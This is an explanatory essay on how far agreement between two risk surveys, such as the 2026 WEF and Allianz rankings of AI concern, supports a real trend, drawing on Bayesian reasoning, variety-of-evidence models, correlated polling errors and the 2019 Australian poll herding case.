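# When two risk surveys agree: judging whether a shared trend is real

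## What it means for two surveys to show the same trend

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* and the insurer Allianz's ranking of business risks both came out on 14 January 2026. The Forum, which hosts the yearly Davos meeting of political and business leaders, announced that anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI) had soared, and Allianz named AI the biggest riser on its list. Each survey naturally seemed to confirm the other.

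Researchers call this kind of reasoning *triangulation*. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining results from several approaches whose main biases are unrelated, so that agreement among them strengthens confidence in the conclusion. Applying this to surveys of *risk perception*, meaning what people believe about a danger as distinct from the danger itself, is harder than it looks. Much depends on which conclusion the agreement is supposed to support.

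### What a genuine trend is a trend in

Suppose 40% of the people in a survey call AI a serious danger one year and 50% do so the next. Someone who calls this a genuine trend may mean only that respondents' answers changed, which the survey organisation can confirm from its own data. More often they mean that opinion changed in the *target population*, the whole group the organisation wants to describe. Sometimes they mean that the danger itself grew.

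American polls on crime show how far apart these claims can be, because the answers can be compared with crime statistics. The polling company Gallup has asked since 1989 whether there is more crime in the country than a year ago. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) makes the comparison. Between 2005 and 2024 crime rates fell nearly every year, yet on average about 69% of respondents said that crime had risen. Fear followed crime rates only loosely. From 1996 to 2024 the rate of violent victimisation dropped from 79.8 to 23.3 per 1,000 people, while the share of Americans afraid to walk alone at night near their homes fell from 43% to 35%. Opinion followed large swings in the homicide rate more closely, but it could still move in the opposite direction. Between 2019 and 2020 the homicide rate rose by 31%, while the share who saw more crime in their own area fell from 43% to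 38%.

Perceived and recorded crime in the US have recently fallen together, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The murder rate fell 18.5% in 2025, to 4.1 per 100,000 residents, according to FBI figures reported by Axios (2026). In October of that year, Gallup (2025) found that 49% of Americans thought crime had increased, down 15 points from a year earlier, and by November 2026 the figure was 46%. But the crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) broke the answers down by party in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who saw crime rising fell from 90% to 35%, while the share of Democrats rose from 29% to 45%. Falling crime cannot easily explain the increase among Democrats, but a new president can. In all but five of the 32 years with a Gallup survey, supporters of the president's party were less likely than supporters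 of the other party to say that crime was up.

Party labels may not be the cause. In Lopez and Graham's analysis of roughly 7,500 respondents from 2009 to 2021, party stopped mattering once they controlled for other factors, whereas people who approved of the president had 55% lower odds of saying that crime had risen. They point out that people may also approve of a president because crime seems to be down. Either way, the drop from 64% to 46% was probably a real change in American opinion but only weak evidence about crime, because a change of president would likely have changed many of the same answers whatever happened to crime.

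A danger can also grow without any sign of it in the surveys. In January 2020, Allianz (2020) ranked health issues such as a pandemic 17th, last of the named risks, with 3% of responses. The Forum's report of the same month counted infectious disease among the world's threats but, as Knutson (2020) noted in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, did not mention COVID-19. The experts' concern rose after the pandemic had begun. A year later, pandemics ranked second on Allianz's list, with 40% of responses, and Allianz (2021) called them "a clearly underestimated risk".

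### From the people who answered to everyone else

Even the middle claim, about opinion in the target population, takes some work to establish, because two kinds of error can separate a sample from its population. *Sampling error* is the random difference between them, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

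1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

or about 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people who split evenly, and half that for 4,000. *Bias* is error in a constant direction, and a larger sample does not remove it. If a survey organisation reaches only keen followers of the news, and 50% of them worry about AI against 40% of the whole population, then questioning 100,000 of them will produce a very precise 50%.

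The formula assumes a *probability sample*, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. Polling organisations approximate this by drawing residential addresses or telephone numbers at random. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed themselves up, often through a website, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), in *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022), warns that people who sign up may differ from those who do not, and that there is no simple way to calculate a margin of error for such samples.

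In practice the contrast is one of degree. Pew Research Center (2023) points out that even with a randomly recruited panel, the chance that a selected person will join, or will answer surveys after joining, is unknown. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, adds that low response rates can reintroduce the selection bias that random sampling is meant to prevent. Good Authority's *Straight talk about polling* says that "just about no sample of humans is really a probability sample". Random recruitment is still worthwhile because it removes one large source of bias, though others remain.

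To measure a trend, the organisation has to repeat the survey. In a *repeated cross-section* it questions a new sample each time, as Gallup does on crime. In a *panel survey* it questions the same people again. The largest household panel survey, according to the UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time*, is Britain's Understanding Society, with about 40,000 households. An opt-in panel, despite the name, is a pool of available respondents, and an organisation that draws fresh people from it every year is running a repeated cross-section.

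Gallup's figures show that far fewer Republicans saw crime rising in 2026 than in 2024, but not how many people changed their minds and how many changed the party they identify with. A panel survey, which interviews the same people each time, could show this if not too many of them dropped out. When each year uses a fresh sample, the measured change also includes sampling error from both years. With 1,000 people in each year and answers near 50%, the margin of error is about 4.4 points for the change, compared with 3.1 for either year alone.

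### Level, direction, size and timing

The *level* is the share of respondents who give a particular answer at one time, and the *change* is the difference in level between two times. Two surveys can agree on the level, or on the direction, size or timing of the change, and they often agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. The invented figures below give the percentage of respondents who say they are "very concerned" about some risk.

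| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A | 30 | 31 | 42 | 43 | +13 points |
| Survey B | 50 | 60 | 61 | 63 | +13 points |

Over the whole period, A and B rise by exactly the same amount. Their levels differ by 20 points in both the first and last years, so they cannot both be right about how many people are very concerned unless they cover different populations or use different questions. The timing also differs, with nearly all of A's rise occurring between 2024 and 2025 and most of B's a year earlier.

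The mismatch in timing affects which explanations fit. A disaster in late 2024 could explain the rise in A but not the rise in B, because B's respondents were already alarmed. The choice of years matters too. A reader who compared only 2024 and 2025 would see a rise of 11 points in A and a rise of one point, well within sampling error, in B.

Direction is the easiest of the four to match. A risk can only move up or down, so two surveys whose rankings changed at random would match about half the time. Direction is also what headlines usually report. The headlines matched in January 2026, but AI had climbed eight places in a year on Allianz's list and one place on the World Economic Forum's ten-year list.

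### When two surveys are independent

Agreement between two surveys supports a trend to the extent that one survey could have been wrong without the other being wrong too. *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2016) states this as a condition on probabilities. Given the truth of the matter, learning whether one source got it right should not change the probability that the other did. Two surveys can meet this condition in some respects but not others.

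Two surveys have *separate samples* if each organisation draws its respondents independently. If one sample is unrepresentative by chance, the other is then no more likely to be. The surveys have *separate methods* if the organisations recruit people differently, word their questions differently or interview by different means, so that a bias in one procedure won't necessarily recur in the other. They have *separate sources of information* if the two groups of respondents learned about the danger by different routes.

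Suppose two firms each survey 1,000 American adults from their own opt-in panels, using the same wording, in the week after a heavily reported accident with an AI system. Nobody answers both surveys, but the methods are nearly identical and most respondents rely on the same few news stories. If both firms find that concern has risen by ten points, sampling error is a very unlikely explanation. A flaw common to opt-in panels, or in the question, could still explain the result. The second survey also adds almost no evidence about whether AI has become more dangerous, because its respondents are reacting to the same news as the first firm's.

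How independent two methods are therefore depends on the claim being tested. Kuorikoski and Marchionni illustrate this with brain imaging. fMRI tracks oxygen in the blood and MEG tracks the tiny currents that neurons produce, so together they give fairly independent evidence of whether a brain region is active. But inferring what mental task the region performs requires the same assumptions about which region does what, whichever method is used, so the two are not independent evidence for that claim. Similarly, two polls with different samples and methods can be good independent evidence that opinion has shifted, but poor evidence, even together, about the danger itself.

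Crime statistics include two sources that measure the danger itself independently. Police figures miss offences that victims never report, and Lopez and Graham suspect that people's readiness to report may shift with their worries about crime. So they also used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people about crimes they have suffered, reported or not. A change in reporting habits could distort the police figures but not the survey figures, and both show broadly the same long decline. The survey is good evidence about crime because respondents describe what happened to them instead of judging the state of the country. Gallup suspects that seeing crime first-hand also steadies opinion, since Republicans and Democrats hardly differ in how often they call crime in their own area serious (11% and 9%).

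Surveys of different populations are partly independent of each other, but they may measure different things under the same name. Allianz's 2026 ranking came from 3,338 risk management experts in 97 countries and territories, so a quirk in how an American pollster recruits adults could hardly have affected it. But a risk manager who ranks AI among the threats to companies for the coming year may be thinking of lawsuits and failed systems, while a member of the public who worries about AI may be thinking of jobs or children.

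Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, separate these two effects in a mathematical model. Two positive reports always support a hypothesis more strongly when they have separate sources of unreliability than when they share one. But when the reports bear on different consequences of the hypothesis, the support is sometimes weaker than if both had tested the same consequence. In one example, a source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each consequence occurs a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report from the same source, on a different consequence, lowers it to 67%, because a source that tends to report "yes" is easier to believe than two such uncommon consequences appearing together. Such reversals occurred in 28% of the possible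 settings where the reports shared their reliability and 18% where they did not.

One practical check is whether opposite trends would have meant that one of the surveys was wrong. If concern about AI had risen among risk managers and fallen among the public, both surveys could still have been right, because fear of lawsuits can grow while fear for jobs fades. A rise in both is decent evidence that several groups have become more worried about something to do with AI, but much weaker evidence for any exact claim about one group.

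## How much a second agreeing survey should change a belief

Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 75%, for example, equals odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

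The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change how strongly anyone believes the claim.

### One survey, then two

Suppose a reader gives even odds to the claim that concern about some risk has risen in the target population. Each survey has an 80% chance of showing a rise if the trend is real and a 30% chance if it is not. These figures are invented, but sampling error alone could produce them. For example, an organisation might survey 1,000 new people in each of two years, find that about half are concerned, and count any increase of more than 1.2 percentage points as a rise. It would find a rise about 80% of the time if concern had gone up by three points, and about 30% if concern had not changed.

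A survey that shows a rise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67. It moves the reader's odds from 1:1 to 2.67:1, which is a probability of 73%. A second, independent survey that also shows a rise multiplies the odds by 2.67 again, to 7.1:1, or 88%.

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the surveys are independent in Kuorikoski and Marchionni's sense, given whether the trend is real. This means that the second survey's chance of showing a rise, 80% if the trend is real and 30% if it is not, does not depend on what the first survey found. Independent surveys will still tend to agree, because both respond to the same trend. Before any results come in, the reader should give the second survey a 55% chance of showing a rise, and this increases to 66% after the first survey shows one.

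The starting odds matter as well. A sceptic who gives the trend only a 20% chance gets to 40% after one survey and 64% after two, so two reasonable people can see the same pair of surveys and still disagree considerably. If one survey shows a rise and the other doesn't, the even-handed reader ends up at 43%, slightly below the starting point, because a survey without a rise has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29.

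### Adding an error that every survey shares

Real surveys can also go wrong together. A *shared error* is an error that pushes two or more surveys the same way, whatever its cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shared error so strong that every survey shows a rise regardless of the truth. Perhaps all the organisations switched to the same alarming question in the second year. The probability that *n* surveys all show a rise is now

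0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8ⁿ if the trend is real, and

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ if it is not.

For one survey, these come to 0.84 and 0.44, a ratio of 1.91, and the reader ends at 66%. For two surveys, they come to 0.712 and 0.272, a ratio of 2.62, and the reader ends at 72%. The second survey therefore multiplies the odds by 1.37 instead of 2.67. The table extends the calculation to more agreeing surveys.

| Surveys, all showing a rise | Trend is real, if no shared error is possible | Trend is real, with a 20% chance of shared error | Shared error is at work |
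|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 31% |
| 2 | 88% | 72% | 41% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 48% |
| 4 | 98% | 72% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 59% | 82% |

Agreement raises confidence in the trend at first and then lowers it, because each new rise has two effects. If the surveys work, it makes a real trend more likely. But it also makes it more likely that the surveys don't work, in which case the reader is back at the 50% they started with. The third column averages the second column and that 50%, weighted by the probabilities in the last column. With four surveys, for instance, there is a 46% chance that the surveys work, in which case the trend is 98% likely, and a 54% chance that they don't, in which case it is 50% likely, so the overall probability of a real trend is 72%.

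The fourth survey to show a rise is the first to lower the probability that the trend is real. After three rises, a fourth has an 87% chance of appearing if the trend is real and a 93% chance if it is not. If there is no trend, the shared error very probably caused the first three rises, and it guarantees a fourth. If the trend is real, the surveys may well be working normally, and a normal survey misses a real trend one time in five.

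In this example, a dissenting survey can make it more likely that the rise is real. One survey without a rise rules out the shared error, so the probability of a real rise is 84% when three out of four surveys show one, compared with 72% when all four do. Analysts of election polls similarly worry when results are too close together.

The practical effect of shared error depends on the 20% chance assigned to it. If that chance were 1%, two agreeing surveys would give a probability of 87%, almost the same as with no shared error, and the probability would peak at 96% after five surveys.

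### Unanimous witnesses

The calculation is similar to one in *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016), whose best-known example is a police line-up. In experiments with simulated crimes, 52% of witnesses picked out the perpetrator when he was there. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody, so an innocent suspect would have a 13% chance of being picked if they chose at random among six people. An identification is therefore about four times as probable if the suspect is guilty.

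Gunn and colleagues then add a 1% chance that the whole line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the police steer the witnesses. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52% with thirteen. Even when only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three.

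The paper links this to a Talmudic passage under which the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, acquitted a defendant whom its judges condemned unanimously. In a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman called the mathematics interesting but was unimpressed by its application to real cases. He could not believe that a growing number of agreeing witnesses makes an identification no better than a guess. He suspected that the result depended heavily on an assumption of independence, and he saw no data on line-ups in the paper.

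The complaint about data is a little too strong, since the witnesses' error rates do come from experiments. But the authors chose the 1% and the 90% themselves, and those two numbers determine where the curve turns. They think 1% is probably optimistic, which may be right but is still a guess. Commenters on Gelman's post added that witnesses can make the same mistake without anyone doing anything wrong. If the culprit was blond and the line-up contains one blond man, everyone may pick him. One commenter doubted that real line-ups ever have enough witnesses for the effect to appear. Another disputed the reading of the Talmud, arguing that the passage is about keeping a case open to new evidence.

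Gunn and colleagues also show that the shape of the curve is sensitive to how the bias works. If biased procedures occur more often with guilty suspects than with innocent ones, long agreement brings the probability of guilt to the share of biased cases that involve a guilty suspect, rather than to 50%. If a faulty procedure still responds slightly to the truth, the probability falls for a while and then climbs again towards certainty. The same happens in the worked example if surveys under the shared error show a rise 99% of the time when the trend is real and 95% of the time when it is not. The probability that the trend is real then reaches 76% with three surveys, falls to 68% with thirteen, and rises to 89% with fifty.

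So we can't assume that real cases will show the same peak or the same slide back to a coin toss without evidence about how often the procedure fails and how it behaves when it does. Gelman's criticism still leaves a limit on what repetition can achieve. The paper's cryptography example shows this limit best because its failure rate is based on measurements. The Rabin–Miller test checks whether a number is prime. Each run wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the probability that *k* runs all wrongly pass it should be at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a memory fault could alter the program so that it passes everything. Gunn and colleagues used Google's records of memory errors to estimate the probability of such a fault at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month of running. The risk of wrongly accepting a number cannot fall below that, however often the computer repeats the test.

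The same limit applies to surveys, and at much more ordinary probabilities. With only two surveys, the limit is a much bigger concern than the reversal. In the worked example, a second rise makes the trend more likely unless the shared error is certain, but by less than it appears to.

### Whether a different source is always better

If shared errors limit what agreement can prove, it seems that a second survey by a different organisation should count for more than a repeat by the first. Philosophers of science call this idea the *variety-of-evidence thesis*. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) state that more varied supporting evidence confirms a hypothesis more than less varied evidence does. The thesis assumes that everything else is equal, so it applies here only if the second organisation is as trustworthy as the first.

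In the worked example, two reported rises bring the reader's confidence that the trend is real to 72% when a single error can affect both surveys. If each survey instead has its own separate 20% chance of an error that forces a rise, that confidence rises to 78%.

But Bovens and Hartmann gave a counterexample to the thesis in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, each source has a probability *r* of being reliable, and nobody knows which sources are. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a* whatever the truth is. Bovens and Hartmann compare two positive reports from one source with one positive report from each of two sources.

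In this example, the hypothesis starts at 50%, each source has a 20% chance of being reliable (*r* = 0.2), and an unreliable source gives a positive report 10% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true (*a* = 0.1). If the reports bear directly on the hypothesis, one positive report raises its probability to 78%. A second positive report raises it to 92% if it comes from a separate source, and to 96% if it comes from the same source.

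This is because the reports are also evidence about the source. An unreliable source rarely gives a positive report in this model, and it gives two in a row only 1% of the time. The probability that the source is reliable therefore rises from 20% to 56% after one positive report and to 93% after two. A reliable source is never wrong in this model, so a positive report from a source that is more likely to be reliable makes the hypothesis more likely to be true. With two separate sources, the evidence about reliability is divided between them, and each ends up only 66% likely to be reliable.

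Separate sources are better than a single source if 1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than zero. A single source is better only when there is more than a 50% chance that any given source is unreliable and would, on a given occasion, produce a negative report. Surveys of trends will seldom meet that condition. A survey whose results were pure noise would show an increase about half the time, and if *a* is one half, the condition cannot hold for any value of *r*, so two organisations are always better than one.

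Osimani and Landes (2021) point out another odd consequence of the model in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. A run of agreeing reports from one source never becomes grounds for suspicion, however long it gets. Gunn and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result because their faulty procedure produces agreement, whereas the model's faulty source reports at random, which tends to break agreement. So the same run of matching reports can be a reason for trust or for suspicion, depending on how a faulty source would behave.

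### Sources that are biased instead of random

Most survey errors repeat from one survey to the next. A leading question biases the answers every year, and a panel with too many keen news readers will have too many next time as well. Claveau (2013) made the general version of this objection in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, replacing the randomiser with a systematically biased source that always gives positive reports or always gives negative ones.

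This removes Bovens and Hartmann's counterexample. With the same numbers, a source is 20% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable source has a 10% chance of being biased towards positive reports. The first positive report brings the probability of the hypothesis to 78%, as before. A second report from the same source on the same point leaves it at 78%, because a reliable source and a biased one would both repeat themselves. A positive report from a separate source still raises it to 92%.

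Claveau's version usually describes surveys better. If an organisation repeats its own survey a week later with the same questions and panel, the repeat can rule out an unlucky sample but doesn't protect against bad questions or a skewed panel. A survey by a separate organisation with its own questions and panel gives some protection against those problems. This matters only if the bias could create a false rise, since a bias that inflates both years' results by the same amount may cancel out.

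### When the second result is about something else

Two surveys rarely test exactly the same thing, which raises another problem for the thesis. Claveau and Grenier keep Claveau's biased sources but let the reports concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In their example of this setup, described earlier, a second positive report lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 79% to 67%.

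Their condition for such a drop can be carried over to the worked example. Let *p* be the chance that a properly working survey shows the result if the trend is real, *q* the chance if it is not, and *s* the chance of a shared error that produces the result regardless. A second agreeing survey raises the probability of the trend only if

*s*(*p* + *q* − 1) + (1 − *s*)*pq* > 0.

In the worked example, *p* + *q* is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Because the sum is above 1, neither term can be negative, so the second survey always helped. The condition can fail only if *p* + *q* is below 1, that is, when a working survey is more likely to miss a real trend than to report a false one. The sum is typically below 1 when the result is fairly unusual even if the trend is real.

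A second agreeing survey can weaken the case for a trend if both surveys report an unusually large rise. Suppose two surveys each report a jump of more than ten points in a year. A working survey would show such a jump 30% of the time if concern is climbing quickly and 2% of the time if it is not. The chance of a shared error is still 20%, and that error would now produce the jump in both surveys. The probability that concern is climbing quickly is 67% after the first survey but falls to 58% after the second. Two working surveys would seldom both find a jump that large, even in a period of rapid change, so a common flaw becomes the better explanation. Readers should therefore look harder for a shared cause when two surveys agree on a dramatic rise than when they agree on a modest one.

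This failure can happen even when sources are reliable, as the source in Claveau and Grenier's own example probably was. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is a usable rule of thumb with many exceptions.

### Surveys that are partly independent

Most pairs of surveys are only partly independent. For example, two organisations may write their own questions but buy respondents from the same panel company. Each step towards independence should make agreement between surveys slightly stronger evidence that a trend is real.

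Even in Claveau's model, where sources can be biased, some steps towards independence weakened the evidence, but only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier found that when the two reports also concern different consequences, such reversals can occur at any level of reliability, and they occur in at least 12% of the settings in that version of their model.

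Landes (2020) traced the problem to Claveau's measure of independence. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, he showed that this measure, which uses exponents, sometimes implies negative probabilities. For one combination of settings, the probability that the first source is reliable while the second is biased towards positive reports is about −0.03%. Probabilities can't be negative, so at least some of the intermediate cases are impossible.

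Landes proposes a measure that moves in a straight line from shared to separate reliability. Halfway along, the probability of any combination of reliable and unreliable sources is the average of its values at the two ends. With this measure, the new reversals disappear from all the models he tests. If separate sources give more support than a shared one, every step from shared to separate adds support. The general reason is that the probability of two positive reports changes in a straight line both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, and the ratio of two such quantities can only rise throughout or fall throughout.

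In the worked example, two rises gave 72% when the surveys shared their 20% chance of error and 78% when each had its own. Halfway between those cases, they give 75%. Two surveys that use the same panel company but different questions therefore deserve some credit for the difference, and a reader doesn't have to worry that a little independence will make matters worse. Landes considers only two reports, and he does not defend the thesis against counterexamples that predate the idea of degrees of independence. The fall from 67% to 58% for two spectacular jumps also remains, because it does not depend on how partial independence is measured.

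### Ordinary mistakes and strong bias

Claveau's reliable sources are always right, and his unreliable ones give reports that don't depend on the truth. Surveys are less extreme. A well-run survey can miss a real trend because of an unlucky sample, and a badly worded one may still reflect what people think. Osimani and Landes include both possibilities in their model. Their reliable source makes random errors. Their biased source doesn't always give a positive report, but it gives one more often than a reliable source would, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

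Two agreeing reports from one source are sometimes stronger evidence than two from separate sources. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* explains that this depends only on how the likelihood ratio of a positive report from a biased source compares with that of a positive report from a reliable source. Two reports from one source are stronger if the biased source has the higher ratio, and reports from separate sources are stronger if the reliable source does. The probability that a source is biased doesn't affect which is stronger.

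With the survey figures used here, a sound survey is 2.67 times as likely to show a rise when the trend is real as when it is not. Suppose a biased survey shows a rise 95% of the time when the trend is real. A rise in that survey would be stronger evidence than a rise in a sound one only if the biased survey showed a false rise less than 36% of the time. A sound survey shows a false rise 30% of the time, so a bias that small would be barely noticeable. People who worry about bias in risk surveys usually have a larger bias in mind.

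If a biased survey shows a false rise 90% of the time, and any given organisation has an even chance of being biased, two rises from the same organisation bring the reader to 63% confidence that the rise is real. Two rises from separate organisations bring them to 68%. Osimani and Landes find that the thesis that separate sources give stronger support holds in most realistic cases, because a biased source is usually very biased. The advantage of a separate organisation is fairly small here, and even that assumes that one organisation's bias doesn't make the other's more likely.

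## Shared errors and the effective number of surveys

In the examples so far, a survey either showed a rise or did not, and a shared error was either present or absent. Real surveys report percentages, and their shared errors can be any size. A short formula for this case gives the *effective number of surveys*, which is the number of independent surveys that would be as informative as the overlapping ones.

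### From correlated errors to an effective number

Suppose *n* surveys estimate the same percentage. Each result is the true figure plus an error. The errors average zero in the long run, and each has the same variance σ², the square of the typical error. The errors of any two surveys have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, knowing that one survey came out too high doesn't help predict the other's error, while if *r* is 1, both are always off by the same amount.

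The variance of the summed errors contains *n* terms of σ², one per survey, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each survey paired with each other survey. Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent surveys has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

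Two surveys with *r* = 0.5 are worth 1.33 independent ones. Five surveys with *r* = 0.6 are worth 1.47, so the last four together add less than half an independent survey. As *n* grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/*r*, which is 1.67 at *r* = 0.6.

The ceiling exists because averaging removes only the errors that the surveys don't share. Each survey's error has a part common to all the surveys and a part of its own, and *r* is the common part's fraction of the variance. If a typical survey is off by 3 points and *r* is 0.6, the common part is typically 3 × √0.6, or 2.3 points, and the average of a thousand such surveys would still be off by about that much.

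Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived limits on the value of such a set. They concentrated on errors that jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), because the mathematics is manageable and the approximation is often reasonable. The simple formula also assumes that all the surveys estimate the same number, are equally accurate, and have the same correlation between every pair.

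How much a second survey adds also depends on whether the two surveys are equally accurate. If the second survey's typical error is twice the first's and the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5, the second survey adds nothing, because its result is statistically the same as the first survey's result with extra noise.

### How large shared errors are in election polls

Measuring *r* requires knowing the truth, so the best evidence comes from elections. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. It used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, when voters' changes of mind should matter little.

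The typical error (the root mean square) was 3.5 percentage points on the Republican share of the two-party vote, about twice what the reported margins of error implied. The usual 95% intervals contained the election result for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated the shared error with a model in which each poll equals the election result, plus a bias shared by all polls of that election, plus an error of its own. Ignoring direction, the shared bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. As a check, they fitted the model to simulated polls that were perfect random samples, and the estimated bias was only 0.2 points.

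These figures allow a rough estimate of *r*. If the biases follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average size of 2.1 points corresponds to a root mean square of about 2.6. The root mean square of the total error in Senate polls was 3.7 points, so *r* is about (2.6/3.7)², or 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.55 for governors and 0.35 for presidential races. The average Senate race in the data had about seven polls, which at *r* = 0.5 gave about as much information as 1.75 independent ones.

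The biases were also correlated between different contests in the same state and year, at 0.39 to 0.50, so polls of a Senate race and polls of a governor's race tend to miss in the same direction. Asking a different question gives only partial protection against shared error if pollsters have trouble reaching the same people or misjudge who will vote.

The shared error varies in size between elections. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* extended the model to 2016 and found a larger bias than in earlier presidential elections, partly because so many voters were undecided. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest review of the years since then in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, written for AAPOR. They measure errors on the margin between the two candidates, which are about twice as large as errors on one candidate's share. Their figures for national presidential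 polls in the last two weeks of each campaign are below.

| Election | Average error of a poll, in either direction | Average error once opposite misses cancel | Party overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | 3.3 | Republican |
| 2004 | 2.3 | 1.4 | Democratic |
| 2008 | 2.2 | 0.1 | Republican |
| 2012 | 3.1 | 3.0 | Republican |
| 2016 | 2.1 | 1.0 | Democratic |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 3.7 | Democratic |
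| 2024 | 2.6 | 2.5 | Democratic |

Averaging the polls removed nearly all of the error in 2008 but almost none in 2024. The 60 national polls in 2024 came from 36 firms and missed by 2.6 points on average, and the average of all 60 missed by 2.5. Nobody could have known before the vote how much of the error averaging would remove.

Even so, state-level presidential polls in 2024 had their smallest error since 1944. Accurate surveys can have highly correlated errors, because *r* measures the fraction of the error that is shared, not the size of the error. If pollsters reduce their own errors but not the shared one, each poll becomes more accurate, but a second poll adds less to the first.

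National and state polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in all three of his elections, while polls in the 2018 and 2022 midterms had little bias. Pasek and colleagues don't know whether the pattern will continue without him on the ballot. So even with hundreds of known results, an estimate of *r* from past elections may not hold for the next one.

### When surveys agree too closely

A shared error moves every survey by the same amount and leaves the spread between them unchanged, so close agreement is no evidence that the shared error is small. Agreement that is too close can be evidence that something is wrong, because sampling error alone should make independent random samples differ. For samples of 1,000 people near 50%, the 3.1-point margin of error corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so about a third of the polls should land more than 1.6 points from their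 average. Differences in method between firms can only widen the spread.

Before the 2019 Australian election, sixteen polls in a row put the governing Coalition on 48% to 49% of the two-party vote, which counts each minor-party vote for whichever of the two main sides the voter ranked higher. The Coalition won with 51.5%. Mark the Ballot's blog post *My initial approach to testing for under-dispersion* (2019) calculated how likely this agreement was if true support was 48.6%, the average of the sixteen polls. The smallest poll, with 707 respondents, would round to 48% or 49% only about 40% of the time, and the largest, with 3,008, almost 60% of the time. Multiplying the sixteen probabilities gives a one in 49,706 chance that every poll would land in that range.

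The post also used a chi-squared test, which takes each poll's distance from the average, divides it by the standard deviation expected for a sample of that size, squares it, and adds up the results. For sixteen independent polls, the total should be about 15, and between 4.6 and 32.8 in 99% of cases. The actual total was 1.68, which has odds of one in 108,282. The polls had a standard deviation of just under half a point, compared with the 1.4 or so expected from their sample sizes. They missed the result by 2.9 points on average.

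Pollsters in such cases may be suspected of *herding*, which means adjusting their results towards other polls or withholding the ones that stand out. This doesn't require dishonesty. Armarium Interreta's *Causes of the 2019 Australian polling failure* (2021) points out that Australian pollsters have many legitimate ways to estimate where minor-party votes will go, and can pick different assumptions when the first result looks implausible. Bonham (2022) describes a likely example from just before the next election, when the firm Roy Morgan switched from an estimate based on respondents' own later preferences, which gave 56.5, to one that assumed votes would flow as they had in 2019, which gave 53.

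The test can't distinguish herding from more innocent causes. Mark the Ballot suggests that online pollsters may have questioned some of the same people repeatedly, so that successive samples were not independent. Another common cause is *weighting*, or counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Weighting by past vote can reduce the spread a great deal. Suppose the previous vote split evenly and 90% of each side's voters stay loyal. If a pollster fixes the sample's past vote at 50:50, chance affects only the number of defectors in the sample. The standard deviation for 1,000 people then falls from 1.6 points to √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 points.

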